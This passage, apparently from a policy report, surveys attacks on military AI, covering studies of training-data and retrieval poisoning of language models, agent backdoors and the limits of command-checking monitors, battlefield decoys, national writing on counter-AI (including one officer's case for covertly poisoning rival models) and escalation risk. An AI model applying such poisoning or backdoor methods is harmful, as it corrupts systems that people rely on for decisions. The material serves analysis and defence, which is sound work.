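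The planted text had a modest effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over its rival. Before further training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. One likely reason is that clean fine-tuning repeatedly draws on a model's general opinions and so overwrites a planted one, but may never affect its response to one particular trigger. An attacker who wants a military model to underestimate an enemy's hostile intentions is trying to plant something closer to a general opinion, which this evidence suggests is harder than planting a response to a trigger.

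Spoiling a model's overall quality is different again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a controlled share of random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text, $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants that depend on model size and training length. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, a developer can reduce this kind of damage by adding clean data. Adding clean data may not weaken hidden triggers in the same way. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), some poisoned examples had little or no effect on their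 own but taught the model a trigger-dependent trait once the researchers added clean data.

An attacker can corrupt a decision-support system faster if it answers questions from a store of documents. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one false document for each question they targeted, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 61 to 91 percent of cases. These rates are high for a single document, but the conditions were easy for the attacker. The models were small, the attacker knew the question in advance, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could add to the store. Two of the three stores held 200 passages or fewer. Success was lowest, at 61 to 63 percent, in the third, which held about 9,100. Size may not explain the difference, because the sets of questions also differed, but a real intelligence archive would contain far more genuine reports to compete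 with the false one.

### Deception in war

The nearest precedent for deceiving an automated targeting system dates from the Vietnam War. In Operation Igloo White, the US Air Force dropped thousands of acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers estimated the position and speed of suspected convoys and staff passed coordinates to strike aircraft, often within minutes. Usually nobody saw the target. In *The Closed World* (1996), a history of Cold War computing, Paul Edwards writes that the North Vietnamese learned to play recordings of truck engines near the sensors and to leave out bags of urine for those that detected human scent, which led American aircraft to bomb empty jungle.

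Edwards also cites a 1971 Senate staff report, according to which the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Deception cannot explain all of the excess, because crews attacking at night counted generously, and from the air a truck that had driven off could look much like one that had burned. The sensors were a poor check on the bombing, since a sensor would go quiet after a strike whether the bombs had hit a truck, a tape recorder or the sensor itself. Nobody knows how many of the false convoys were recordings. But the case shows that a cheap deception could work for a long time against an expensive system whose operators measured success mainly with the system's own data.

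In Ukraine both sides use decoys heavily. The Washington Post reported in August 2022, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden replicas of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The officials had an obvious interest in the story, and the replicas probably fooled people watching drone video rather than an AI system. Such cases show that a reconnaissance chain can be deceived, but not whether adding a recognition model makes it easier to deceive.

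In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres across the wings and bodies of bombers parked at their bases. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This may be the clearest public evidence that a physical change in wartime has defeated image recognition of a kind armed forces use. Tyres alter an aircraft's outline enough for a satellite to see the change, whereas a finely printed pattern does not. Moore gave no failure rate, and a human analyst would have little trouble recognising a bomber covered in tyres. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers at their bases, including some with tyres on their wings.

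Russia may also be publishing text online that is meant for language models. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, yet they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project. That research group suggested in early 2025 that the articles might be intended for AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of their answers.

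Later in 2025 Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reported much lower figures than NewsGuard's from four chatbots. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often to warn that a claim was disputed. The references were concentrated in answers to obscure questions that few reliable sources covered. NewsGuard had picked claims it knew the network was pushing and had worded some questions to invite a false answer, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Some chatbots also linked to the network's articles, which suggests they found them by searching the web while answering. The network's effect therefore looks more like that of a false report in a document store than that of a poisoned model.

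None of this shows that the network has influenced a military system, but the gap in reliable sources would matter to such a system. Intelligence staff often ask about a village, militia leader or bridge that hardly anyone has written about, and a flood of planted articles could supply most of what a model finds. Graf and colleagues raise a similar worry about languages with little text online, where an attacker needs less material to dominate the available text.

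### What the defences can and cannot do

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each item came from and giving more weight to trusted sources. It suits a vehicle classifier, because an army can collect the images itself and control who labels them, but it is much less suited to a language model trained on the web. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the ones they wrote read like ordinary technical prose. Graf and colleagues suggest separating users' comments from the main text of a page and comparing snapshots of the page over time, which would help with the route they studied. Intelligence staff cannot filter out an enemy's writing, since reading it is their job.

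Sensor fusion makes attacks harder. Even for systems that use only cameras, RAND's team advised running models at several image sizes, since a patch that fools the software at one scale will rarely fool it at all of them. But merging sensor data badly can undo the benefit of having several sensors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the death of a pedestrian whom an experimental Uber self-driving car struck in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A majority vote among the sensors would also have failed, because two of the three had not identified her correctly.

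Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a continuous record of each object and adds new detections to it, even when sensors disagree about what the object is. That should help against an attack on one sensor, but it may help less against a good physical decoy, because a continuous record would make the decoy look more established.

An army could prepare for the theft of a model by dividing its training data, building several models and keeping all but one in reserve. RAND's team tried this with three models, each of which was weaker because it was trained on only a third of the data. Under attack by someone who knew nothing about them, they scored 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. The team thought the method worth considering only if theft was very likely. Scrambling the pixels of every image before passing it to the model made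 the attacks less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by about 20 percent.

Monitoring matters most once prevention has failed, and its value depends on speed. RAND's team compared the problem with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever noticed first and replaced it fastest. A software fix for a known adversarial input may take hours and retraining staff may take weeks, but noticing the attack could take any length of time. In RAND's imagined search, people reviewed only what the software had flagged, so they would never have seen a vehicle hidden from the software. To catch such an attack, an army would have to check a random sample of the images its software had dismissed, which uses up staff time the software was meant to save.

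For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking each command before it runs, because every backdoor of this kind must eventually produce a harmful command. This would work poorly for decision support, where a system that ranks targets or summarises intelligence produces a judgement. A corrupted judgement need not contain anything that a monitor could forbid. To detect the corruption, the monitor would need the right answer, or be able to work it out from the raw sources.

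### What nobody has measured

According to DARPA's programme outline, *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested these attacks in settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and the operational risks "remain largely unknown." DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for a team to attack American systems under more realistic conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, has said through DARPA that nobody has a well-developed way to assess battlefield AI already in service. BAE Systems, a defence company, received $3.9 million to develop tools for the programme, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026).

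SABER's design improves on RAND's in some ways. Like RAND's imagined attackers, SABER's will receive different amounts of information about their target, but they will face real vehicles and, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), must consider several sensors at once. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. The results will concern vehicles and drones that steer themselves, as the programme does not cover staff who read a target list and decide what to do about it.

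Poisoning is even harder to rehearse. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of recommendations to the US government, urges officials to organise mock attacks on leading AI companies, modelled on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. But the paper acknowledges uncertainty about how to run such an exercise for poisoned pretraining data. In a realistic version, the team would have to plant material before a training run and wait for the finished model.

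Accuracy figures only partly show how well an attack on a decision-support system works, because the effect also depends on how people respond to the errors. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 73 percent to 18, the commander may send reserves to the wrong valley, or an officer may glance at the images and switch the software off. An armed force could measure the effect by running the same exercise with two staffs, secretly corrupting the data that one of them receives, and comparing their decisions and the time it takes anyone to notice. Some may already have done this, but no such results are public. Wartime cases are a poor substitute because a deception usually becomes known when someone discovers it or boasts about it, so the most successful ones may be missing from the record.

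## What do armed forces say about attacking an enemy's AI?

Successful deceptions seldom become public, so military writing is the other main evidence of how far states have taken these attacks. It shows what officers hope to do, which may be well ahead of what they can do. Doctrine, which an armed force formally adopts and teaches, carries more weight than a signed article in a military newspaper, which represents only its author's views even when the newspaper is an official one.

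China, the United States, NATO and Russia have all published official texts on using or protecting AI, but none appears to have published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI. Classified doctrine may exist, and the Chinese military keeps even its general rules for joint operations secret. Most public writing on the subject is opinion from officers, military academics and analysts.

### China's three targets

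The most developed scheme appeared in a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and proposes attacks on each. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes the article without naming its authors. The article is probably the one by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) list in *PLA Watch #5*, a survey of that month's Chinese military writing.

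Attacks on data begin with deceiving the enemy's sensors. Troops can coat a vehicle or fit it with emitters so that it looks like another type to a camera, radar or heat sensor, and they can even imitate another vehicle's engine vibration. Attackers can also feed junk and corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logical tricks to exploit a model's weak points. One idea is to interfere with the "reward", the score by which some systems learn which actions to prefer, so that the software keeps searching where there is nothing to find. The proposed attacks on computing power are a "hard kill", meaning physical or cyber strikes on data centres and their links, or a "soft kill", meaning flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's processors waste capacity on it.

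The paper describes attacking all three targets at once as the most reliable method. An army that doubts its data can check other sensors, and one that loses a data centre can run a smaller model elsewhere, so a combined attack removes the means of recovery. But it is also conspicuous. If jamming freezes the screens, staff will start to doubt whatever appeared on them just before, and planted data may lose their value.

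PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so its editors are unlikely to print anything the leadership would reject. But its theory pages contain debate as well as policy. Morris and colleagues read seven articles about data that it published that month and were struck by how frankly the writers admitted the PLA's own problems. These included incompatible equipment, units that don't share data, and officers who either trust intuition over analysis or rely too heavily on automated systems.

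The 2025 article sets out a plan of attack, but PLA writers had been discussing the idea for years, at first as a warning to their own side. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020), listing the risks of military AI, wrote that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) recalled how the Allies hid their choice of Normandy for the 1944 landings by sending twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area and dropping twice the weight of bombs there. German analysts could count the flights correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The contributor expected such deception to spread from people to machines and to continue in peacetime.

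The plan also fits an older Chinese idea. PLA theorists have long described war as a contest between systems, in which one side can win by paralysing the other's system without destroying all its parts. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for RAND, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, found that Chinese writers recommend attacking the enemy's flow of information, its key functions such as command and reconnaissance, the structure that connects them, and the tempo of its operations. Software that merges sensor data and speeds up targeting is an obvious target because it contributes to all four.

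He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong, writing in PLA Daily in July 2026, apply the same reasoning to command posts. They describe a command post as a hub for information and decisions, and argue that an attacker should try to disable its functions rather than destroy the building. In their view, a small weapon that hits the right component might set off failures across the system and achieve as much as a far heavier one. They don't explain how an attacker would identify that component or confirm that the failures had happened.

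They also disagree with the counter-AI writers about how easily AI can be deceived. The 2025 scheme assumes that AI targeting is easy to fool. He, Xu and Liu think AI makes deception harder, because a model can combine radio emissions, heat, terrain and the timing of messages, and so recognise a headquarters by the rhythm of its decisions despite camouflage and false signals. Both could be right, since some systems rely on one kind of sensor and others cross-check several. But PLA planners can't assume that the enemy's AI is easier to fool than their own unless they can explain why.

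### The decoys at Zhurihe

Defense One recounts a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in Inner Mongolia. A Blue force, playing the enemy, fired on a Red force's artillery and appeared to destroy one wave of batteries after another. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the directors stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander had filled the range with decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. They fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue gave away its own guns' positions by shooting at them.

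That last step caused the damage. Wasting an enemy's shells is useful, but the decoys also drew fire that revealed the guns' positions to anyone watching for it. If software passes targets to the guns faster, the guns reveal themselves sooner. Blue also seems to have mistaken smoke for a successful strike, as American airmen did over the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

The exercise is weak evidence about AI. Defense One does not report the exercise's date or the number of decoys, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. Nothing suggests that anyone repeated the exercise with Blue's AI switched off, so it is unclear whether the software made Blue easier to fool than officers watching drone video would have been.

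Other Chinese training and research have a similar emphasis. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study presented a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship, and another that year, by PLA researchers, listed polluted data, backdoors and adversarial attacks among soft-kill techniques. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found that the PLA's requests for proposals emphasised AI that would counter perceived American military strengths. A People's Daily article of January 2026, summarised in English by Chinascope, described using AI in electronic warfare to make opponents waste fire on decoys while real forces move through the gaps. Its author believed that such methods were moving from theory into service, but a newspaper article is weak evidence of that.

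Chinese firms sell much of the equipment. JX Gauss advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false targets. Armies would buy this equipment even if no enemy used AI. Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin and RealAI sell software that tests models for weaknesses or blocks malicious inputs. They market it as defence, though Defense One points out that the same tools improve the skills needed for attack.

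Much of the Chinese writing concerns the PLA's own officers. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI, and recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice. A November 2026 article in the newspaper argued that AI has embedded uncertainty, less visibly, in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. In December another contributor called human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war. Officers who follow these recommendations will be harder to deceive but slower, and speed is one of the main reasons for buying the software.

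In a 2026 article in the Taiwanese navy's professional journal, Chang Chih-wei proposes using similar methods against China. He worries that the PLA's AI wargaming systems can infer the positions of forces that Taiwan has hidden and predict its unconventional moves. He urges the navy to develop ways of polluting the systems' data and tricking them, so that the games give wrong answers. His proposal is not Taiwanese policy. Taiwan might be able to carry out part of it without breaking into PLA systems, by holding exercises that differ from how it plans to fight, but it is unclear whether the PLA would feed those exercises into its games.

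### The American case for poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, an army lawyer who was then a graduate student, makes the fullest American argument for attack. He urges the United States to secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime. The Lieber Institute at West Point published the piece as his personal view, with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the army's position.

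Conti argues that poisoning costs little compared with what the victim must spend to find and remove it. It weakens an enemy's reconnaissance and targeting before a war begins, without an open attack and without killing anyone. If an agent in a laboratory, university or military contractor plants the material, the victim will find it nearly impossible to trace. In his view, American forces benefit even if the attack works imperfectly. A model that misidentifies their vehicles protects them directly. If officers stop trusting the model, they return to slower human analysis, and if they distrust it but keep using it, it still causes delays and misfires. Conti would add camouflage and decoys designed to trigger the model's errors.

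Conti rejects the claim that corrupted data will "ensure" misidentification and says only that it may make it more likely. He acknowledges that rivals are learning to validate their data and monitor their models, and that they can poison American systems in return. The United States is especially exposed because it uses so much open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a corrupted system kills civilians, its owner may blame Washington. Poisoning may also erode trust in AI around the world. Conti still thinks national security and the safety of American troops justify the risk, provided there is legal authority and ethical oversight.

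The advantages Conti lists are hard to obtain together. An attacker can cause lasting secret errors or open doubt about the model, but can't count on both for long, because distrust begins only when somebody notices errors and looks for the cause. Even if the army never finds the poison, it will probably retrain or replace a model that performs badly, and may remove the poison without knowing it was there.

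Conti calls a compromised engineer the surest method, but also the most difficult and risky. An agent with that access could instead report what the model can do, and an intelligence agency might well prefer that. Handing a rival corrupted technical material also has a discouraging precedent. According to the journalist James Risen, the CIA tried in 2000 to pass Iran flawed designs for part of a nuclear weapon, in an operation called Merlin, and the Russian scientist who carried them noticed the flaw.

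Planting the triggers may be "bloodless," but a targeting model that errs may direct fire at the wrong people. Conti proposes tailoring the triggers so that they work only in clearly defined military situations. That requires the attacker to predict how a foreign army will use the model, perhaps years ahead.

### What official American texts cover

Conti wants the Pentagon to pair its technical defences with "covert operational doctrine". Official American texts from 2025 and 2026 confirm a gap in such doctrine, at least in public, as they deal mainly with protecting American systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions data poisoning as a threat to AI on which the government relies. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a security policy for its own AI, covering dangers such as tampered models and prompt injection. The Pentagon's AI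 strategy of January 2026 comes closest to offence. Under its Swarm Forge project, combat units and technology companies are to try out new ways of "fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities", but the strategy does not explain what fighting against them involves.

Conti finds authority for poisoning in general rules on covert action, intelligence and special operations, but acknowledges that the Pentagon manual he cites does not define specific cyber techniques. Existing doctrine gives American commanders much of what they would need, under other names. The joint publication on cyberspace operations classifies manipulating an enemy's information as a form of attack. Under the joint publication on military deception, planners choose an enemy decision-maker, decide what they want that person to do, and send false information through channels the person trusts, such as the enemy's own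 sensors.

AI decision support fits awkwardly into that scheme because it passes information to the commander and also makes some of the judgments the commander would otherwise make. A planner who has studied an enemy general for years may know what would persuade the general but not what would change the output of the general's software. A counter-AI doctrine would also have to cover how staffs should study the software.

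Analysts outside the services have mostly called for better defence. Defense One warns of a "deception gap". It recommends giving the forces that play the enemy in American exercises their own AI reconnaissance and deception kits, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. Probasco and Sam Bresnick write that AI analysis "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy", and that this could also affect civilian uses of data.

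### NATO's forecast of attacks on itself

NATO publishes even less about attack, partly because it has few means of its own. It relies on members to volunteer offensive cyber operations, and Kunertova warns that waiting for member governments to act could delay its response in a crisis. Its AI strategy, revised in 2024, is about adopting AI responsibly and guarding against hostile uses.

The closest thing to a NATO view of counter-AI operations is Kunertova's March 2026 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The partnership does not make the study NATO policy. Kunertova surveyed open sources, interviewed experts and held a closed workshop to examine how adversaries might attack NATO's AI, rather than how NATO should attack theirs.

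The experts thought four attacks most likely: blinded sensors, misinformation, cut cables and espionage at suppliers. Poisoned training data, which is central to Conti's argument, is not among them, though Kunertova discusses it elsewhere as a real vulnerability. The experts may have expected opponents to use what they already have, such as jammers, ships and spies. The ranking reflects their informed opinion and does not draw on a count of attempted attacks.

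Kunertova's advice is also defensive. NATO should rehearse with backup systems for transmitting information, diversify its sources of early warning, and write rules for dealing with AI companies, including rules for civilian software engineers in war zones. It should also hide how its sensitive AI works, so that opponents cannot predict it. Kunertova adds that this secrecy must not weaken accountability within the alliance, which may be difficult, because an ally that can't see how a system works cannot easily check whether someone has corrupted it.

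### Russia's older vocabulary

Two concepts in Russian military writing would cover attacks on AI, though both are older than the technology. Staff writers use "disorganisation" for breaking up an enemy's command and control with missiles, artillery, special forces and electronic warfare. The Russian defence ministry's published definition of electronic warfare includes acting on an enemy's command, communications and reconnaissance equipment to change the quality of the military information passing through it. This wording would cover false data as well as jamming.

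Reflexive control, a theory developed in the 1960s by the Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre, aims to steer an enemy who can still function. The initiator works out how the opponent reasons, then supplies information that will lead the opponent to choose, apparently freely, the action the initiator wants. Timothy Thomas, an American analyst of Russian military thought, traced its military use in a 2004 article in the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies*.

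Thomas cites a 1995 article by Colonel S. Leonenko, who thought computers would make reflexive control harder, because they process information quickly and accurately and might detect a trick. But he thought they could sometimes make it easier, because they lack human intuition. Chinese writers disagreed along nearly the same lines in 2025 and 2026. Reflexive control of software might be easier to rehearse than reflexive control of a general, since an attacker can test false information on a copy of the model.

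None of this amounts to a Russian counter-AI doctrine. Reflexive control is mainly a theory that military academics discuss, and Western writers may have given it more importance than Russian staffs do. The defence ministry came close to the idea in 2011, when it published its views on the armed forces' activities in information space. Its definition of information war included forcing a state to take decisions in its opponent's interest. But the ministry was defining a danger, not setting out a method for Russian forces to use. The military's recent public statements about AI concern systems such as Svod, which it wants to build and protect.

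### Striking the computers

Armed forces have already struck data centres, though not always because of AI. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion. Ukraine kept its government running because it had moved important data to commercial clouds abroad.

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites to keep customers' services running if one fails. The strikes impaired two of the three sites in the Emirates, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

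Iran's Fars news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, described the Bahrain strike as an attempt to establish what part such centres play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. This sounds more like a justification than a plan, since hitting a building with a drone reveals little about whose software runs inside it. Later in the month another Iranian agency, Tasnim, listed regional offices and facilities of American technology companies, including Palantir's, as targets.

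The strikes probably had little effect on American targeting. The known disruption affected civilian customers such as banks and a ride-hailing company, and Amazon's regions for classified American work are in the United States. So the Iranian case supports only part of the Chinese argument for hard kill. It shows that a state can reach commercial computing with cheap drones and will cite military use as grounds for doing so, but not that such strikes slow an enemy's decisions.

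It also casts some doubt on the view of Kunertova's experts, who ranked computing power as the least vulnerable part of military AI. That may be true for a hardened government site or a network with spare capacity on another continent, but it is less true for allies that keep their computing close to the front and share it with commercial customers.

### Common ground and gaps

Writers in China, Russia and the United States agree that an attacker should target an enemy's ability to decide. Chinese authors describe the target as a system's function, Russian authors as control, and American deception planners as the decision-maker. They also expect attackers to use several methods together. Conti proposes using decoys to exploit poisoned models, the 2025 Chinese scheme combines false data with jamming and missiles, and Kunertova describes cyber, electromagnetic and physical attacks on the same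 systems. The official texts that exist focus on protecting a state's own AI.

These sources leave out most of what a commander would need to keep such attacks under control. The most obvious gap is who should authorise them in peacetime. An attacker may have to poison a model years before a war, and the PLA Daily contributor of 2021 expected data deception in peace as well as war but did not discuss authorisation. Conti suggests covert action, with the president's approval and notice to Congress, but this is one officer's proposal about American law.

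Artillery staffs have procedures for judging whether a strike worked, but no comparable procedure is public for judging whether an enemy's model has accepted false data. At Zhurihe, Red could see that Blue was firing at the decoys. An attacker who has corrupted an intelligence summary or a forecast may see no effect, and could mistake an unrelated enemy error for success.

The published writing also contains little on how to end such attacks. At a ceasefire, an attacker who wants a rival's poisoned model fixed may have to admit to poisoning it. There is no agreement on which systems to leave alone. Conti would avoid those that support civilian infrastructure but doesn't mention nuclear warning systems. Kunertova urges NATO members to settle which attacks on AI would cross a threshold and what would trigger a response, so that work is unfinished even within one alliance.

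## Do these attacks make a crisis more likely to escalate?

Military writers who recommend attacking an enemy's AI say little about how the enemy would respond if it found out. In calm times it might protest, or quietly repair the software. In a crisis, when both governments are already trying to judge whether the other is about to attack, the discovery could convince the enemy that an attack is imminent. Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope past a threshold that a participant considers significant, so an operation can be escalatory without destroying anything.

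There is no public record of a counter-AI operation against a decision-support system during a crisis between major powers. The debate therefore relies on reasoning, on what followed ordinary cyber attacks, and on games and experiments that mostly studied slightly different questions.

### Accident, error and choice

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 CSET policy brief by Hoffman and Kim, describes three ways a failure in an AI system could lead to a wider conflict: accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation.

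Accidental escalation happens when an operation causes failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a state overloads the servers that run its rival's targeting software, intending only to delay strikes for a few hours. If the rival's air defence units get their radar picture from the same servers, they lose it too, and a nervous crew may fire at whatever it can still detect. Attackers rarely have a full map of the network they are attacking. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine, spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world and did damage that American officials put at about $10 billion. Machine-learning models are also unpredictable, because the attacker can't be sure how a model will respond to an untested input. A pattern meant to make tanks look like trucks might make them look like missile launchers.

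In inadvertent escalation, bad information leads a government to take a step that it thinks is justified but its rival considers a serious provocation. In the invented border case, the army's leaders might mistake the neighbour's dummy tanks for an invasion force, call up reservists and put bombers on alert. The neighbour, which wanted only a diversion, would then face a mobilised enemy. Hoffman and Kim point out that a badly trained system, or one applied to the wrong problem, can also supply bad information without any attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) reports that interviews and a tabletop exercise also raised the opposite danger, that poisoned data could leave leaders unable to decide anything.

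Deliberate escalation occurs when a government learns that somebody has compromised one of its AI systems, can't tell how much of its ability to fight remains, and chooses to act before things get worse. Hoffman and Kim limit this pathway to situations where conflict already appears imminent.

The safeguards Hoffman and Kim recommend for detecting compromised systems may reduce one risk of escalation and increase another. Less bad information should reach commanders, but armies should also discover more compromises, some of them in the middle of a crisis. An army can avoid much of this problem by auditing its models regularly in peacetime, when finding a backdoor leads to an investigation rather than a debate about whether to strike.

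### The arithmetic of striking first

The deliberate pathway depends on a comparison that nuclear strategists worked out during the Cold War. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the harm a superpower would suffer if it struck first with the harm it might suffer if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. The same comparison applies to any military crisis, and some invented numbers show how an attack on decision systems could change it.

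Suppose a war costs a state 80 if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy does, because a first strike destroys some of the forces that would otherwise hit back. Peace costs nothing. A state that strikes pays 80 for certain. A state that waits pays 100 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it doesn't. If $p$ is the state's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack, waiting costs $100p$ on average, and striking is cheaper only when $100p$ is more than 80. The state strikes once it thinks war more than 80 percent likely. With $F$ for the cost of striking first and $S$ for the cost of being struck first, the threshold is

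$$p^* = \frac{F}{S}$$

Now the state discovers that its rival has corrupted its warning and command software. It expects to react slowly and badly to an attack, so its expected loss from being struck first rises to 160. If its expected loss from striking first is still 80, the threshold for striking first falls to 50 percent. A government that thinks war is 60 percent likely would now strike, though it would have waited before it discovered the corruption.

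But the state also needs its software when it attacks. If the compromise raises losses in both kinds of war by 60 percent, the state loses 128 by striking first and 160 by being struck, and the threshold is again 80 percent.

| Effect of the compromise | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | State strikes if it thinks war more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 80 | 100 | 80 percent |
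| Hurts only the ability to absorb an attack | 80 | 160 | 50 percent |
| Raises both costs in proportion | 128 | 160 | 80 percent |
| Adds the same amount to both costs | 140 | 160 | 88 percent |
| Hurts mainly the ability to attack | 120 | 130 | 92 percent |

If the compromise raises the first cost by a fraction $a$ and the second by a fraction $b$, the new threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{F(1+a)}{S(1+b)}$$

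and it falls only when $b$ is larger than $a$. The total damage doesn't matter. A severe compromise that hurts attack and defence equally leaves the temptation to strike where it was, while a modest one that hurts only defence increases it.

The other two pathways can raise $p$, a state's estimate of the likelihood of war. Bad information can persuade a state that war is 85 percent likely when a sound assessment would put it at 30, so the state strikes even though its threshold is still 80. An accident, such as a blinded air defence crew firing a missile, also raises the other side's estimate. The effects can combine. A government that discovers the compromise might raise its estimate from 40 to 55 percent. It would still wait if its threshold were 80, but the threshold has also fallen to 50, so it strikes.

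The model leaves out the allies a state may lose and the condemnation it may face if it starts a war. These consequences make striking first less attractive and help explain why governments seldom come near the threshold. The model also leaves out options between striking and waiting, such as dispersing aircraft, switching off the suspect software or calling the rival. Some of these steps make an enemy attack less damaging and so push the threshold back up. But a government might shoot down a drone or disable a satellite at a much lower estimated probability of war than it would need for a full attack, and such a step may be enough to start a war.

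### Does compromise hurt attack as much as defence?

This is the main point in dispute, though the people who disagree about these attacks seldom put it that way.

One view is that compromising an opponent's military AI mostly hinders attacks, which would make a first strike less likely. A first strike against modern forces requires a long and accurate list of targets, which software like Maven helps to produce. A defender can fall back on simpler orders, such as to scatter, dig in and fire on whatever crosses the border. A general who suspects that half the targets on a list are decoys has a good reason not to open fire. Major Conti's case for poisoning Chinese and Russian models depends on something similar, since he wants their targeting to fail against American vehicles.

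However, the side that strikes first chooses the moment. Its staff can spend weeks checking targets by hand and can concentrate on airfields and ports, which don't move. The side that waits must react within minutes or hours of the attack, when its officers have the least time to check anything and rely most on the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), as AI speeds up conventional war, countries may also fear that they could lose before their leaders have time for a reasoned decision.

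The type of attack probably matters more than either general argument. A backdoor that the victim finds before anyone has used it comes closest to the dangerous row of the table. The software works today but will fail when the enemy shows the trigger, presumably at the start of an invasion. A first strike made now would use working software, so the expected loss from striking stays at 80, while the expected loss from waiting rises to 160. A target list already full of false entries is less dangerous in this respect, because it would mislead the victim's own first strike.

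Repair can remove the pressure if it is fast enough. If analysts can check the border images by hand within a day, the loss from being struck falls back towards 100 before anyone needs to decide. If the army needs several weeks to retrain a model and has no older system to use meanwhile, the pressure lasts that long. This is a strong reason to keep the systems that Maven replaced in working order.

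The operation that Conti proposes could make the victim less inclined to strike but the attacker more so. If poisoning has made the victim's retaliation less accurate, the attacker's loss from striking first might fall from 80 to 50, which would lower its threshold for striking first to 50 percent. The attacker may also have little time to use this advantage, because the victim could retrain its model at any time. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game about nuclear forces with 580 players to test whether this kind of confidence leads to more aggressive campaigns, along with the more familiar worry about uncertainty.

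### What a discovery tells the victim

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a Sino-American crisis might escalate, explains how a state could mistake an opponent's spying for preparations to attack, and so attack first. This mistake is possible because the access intruders need to read files often also allows them to damage those files.

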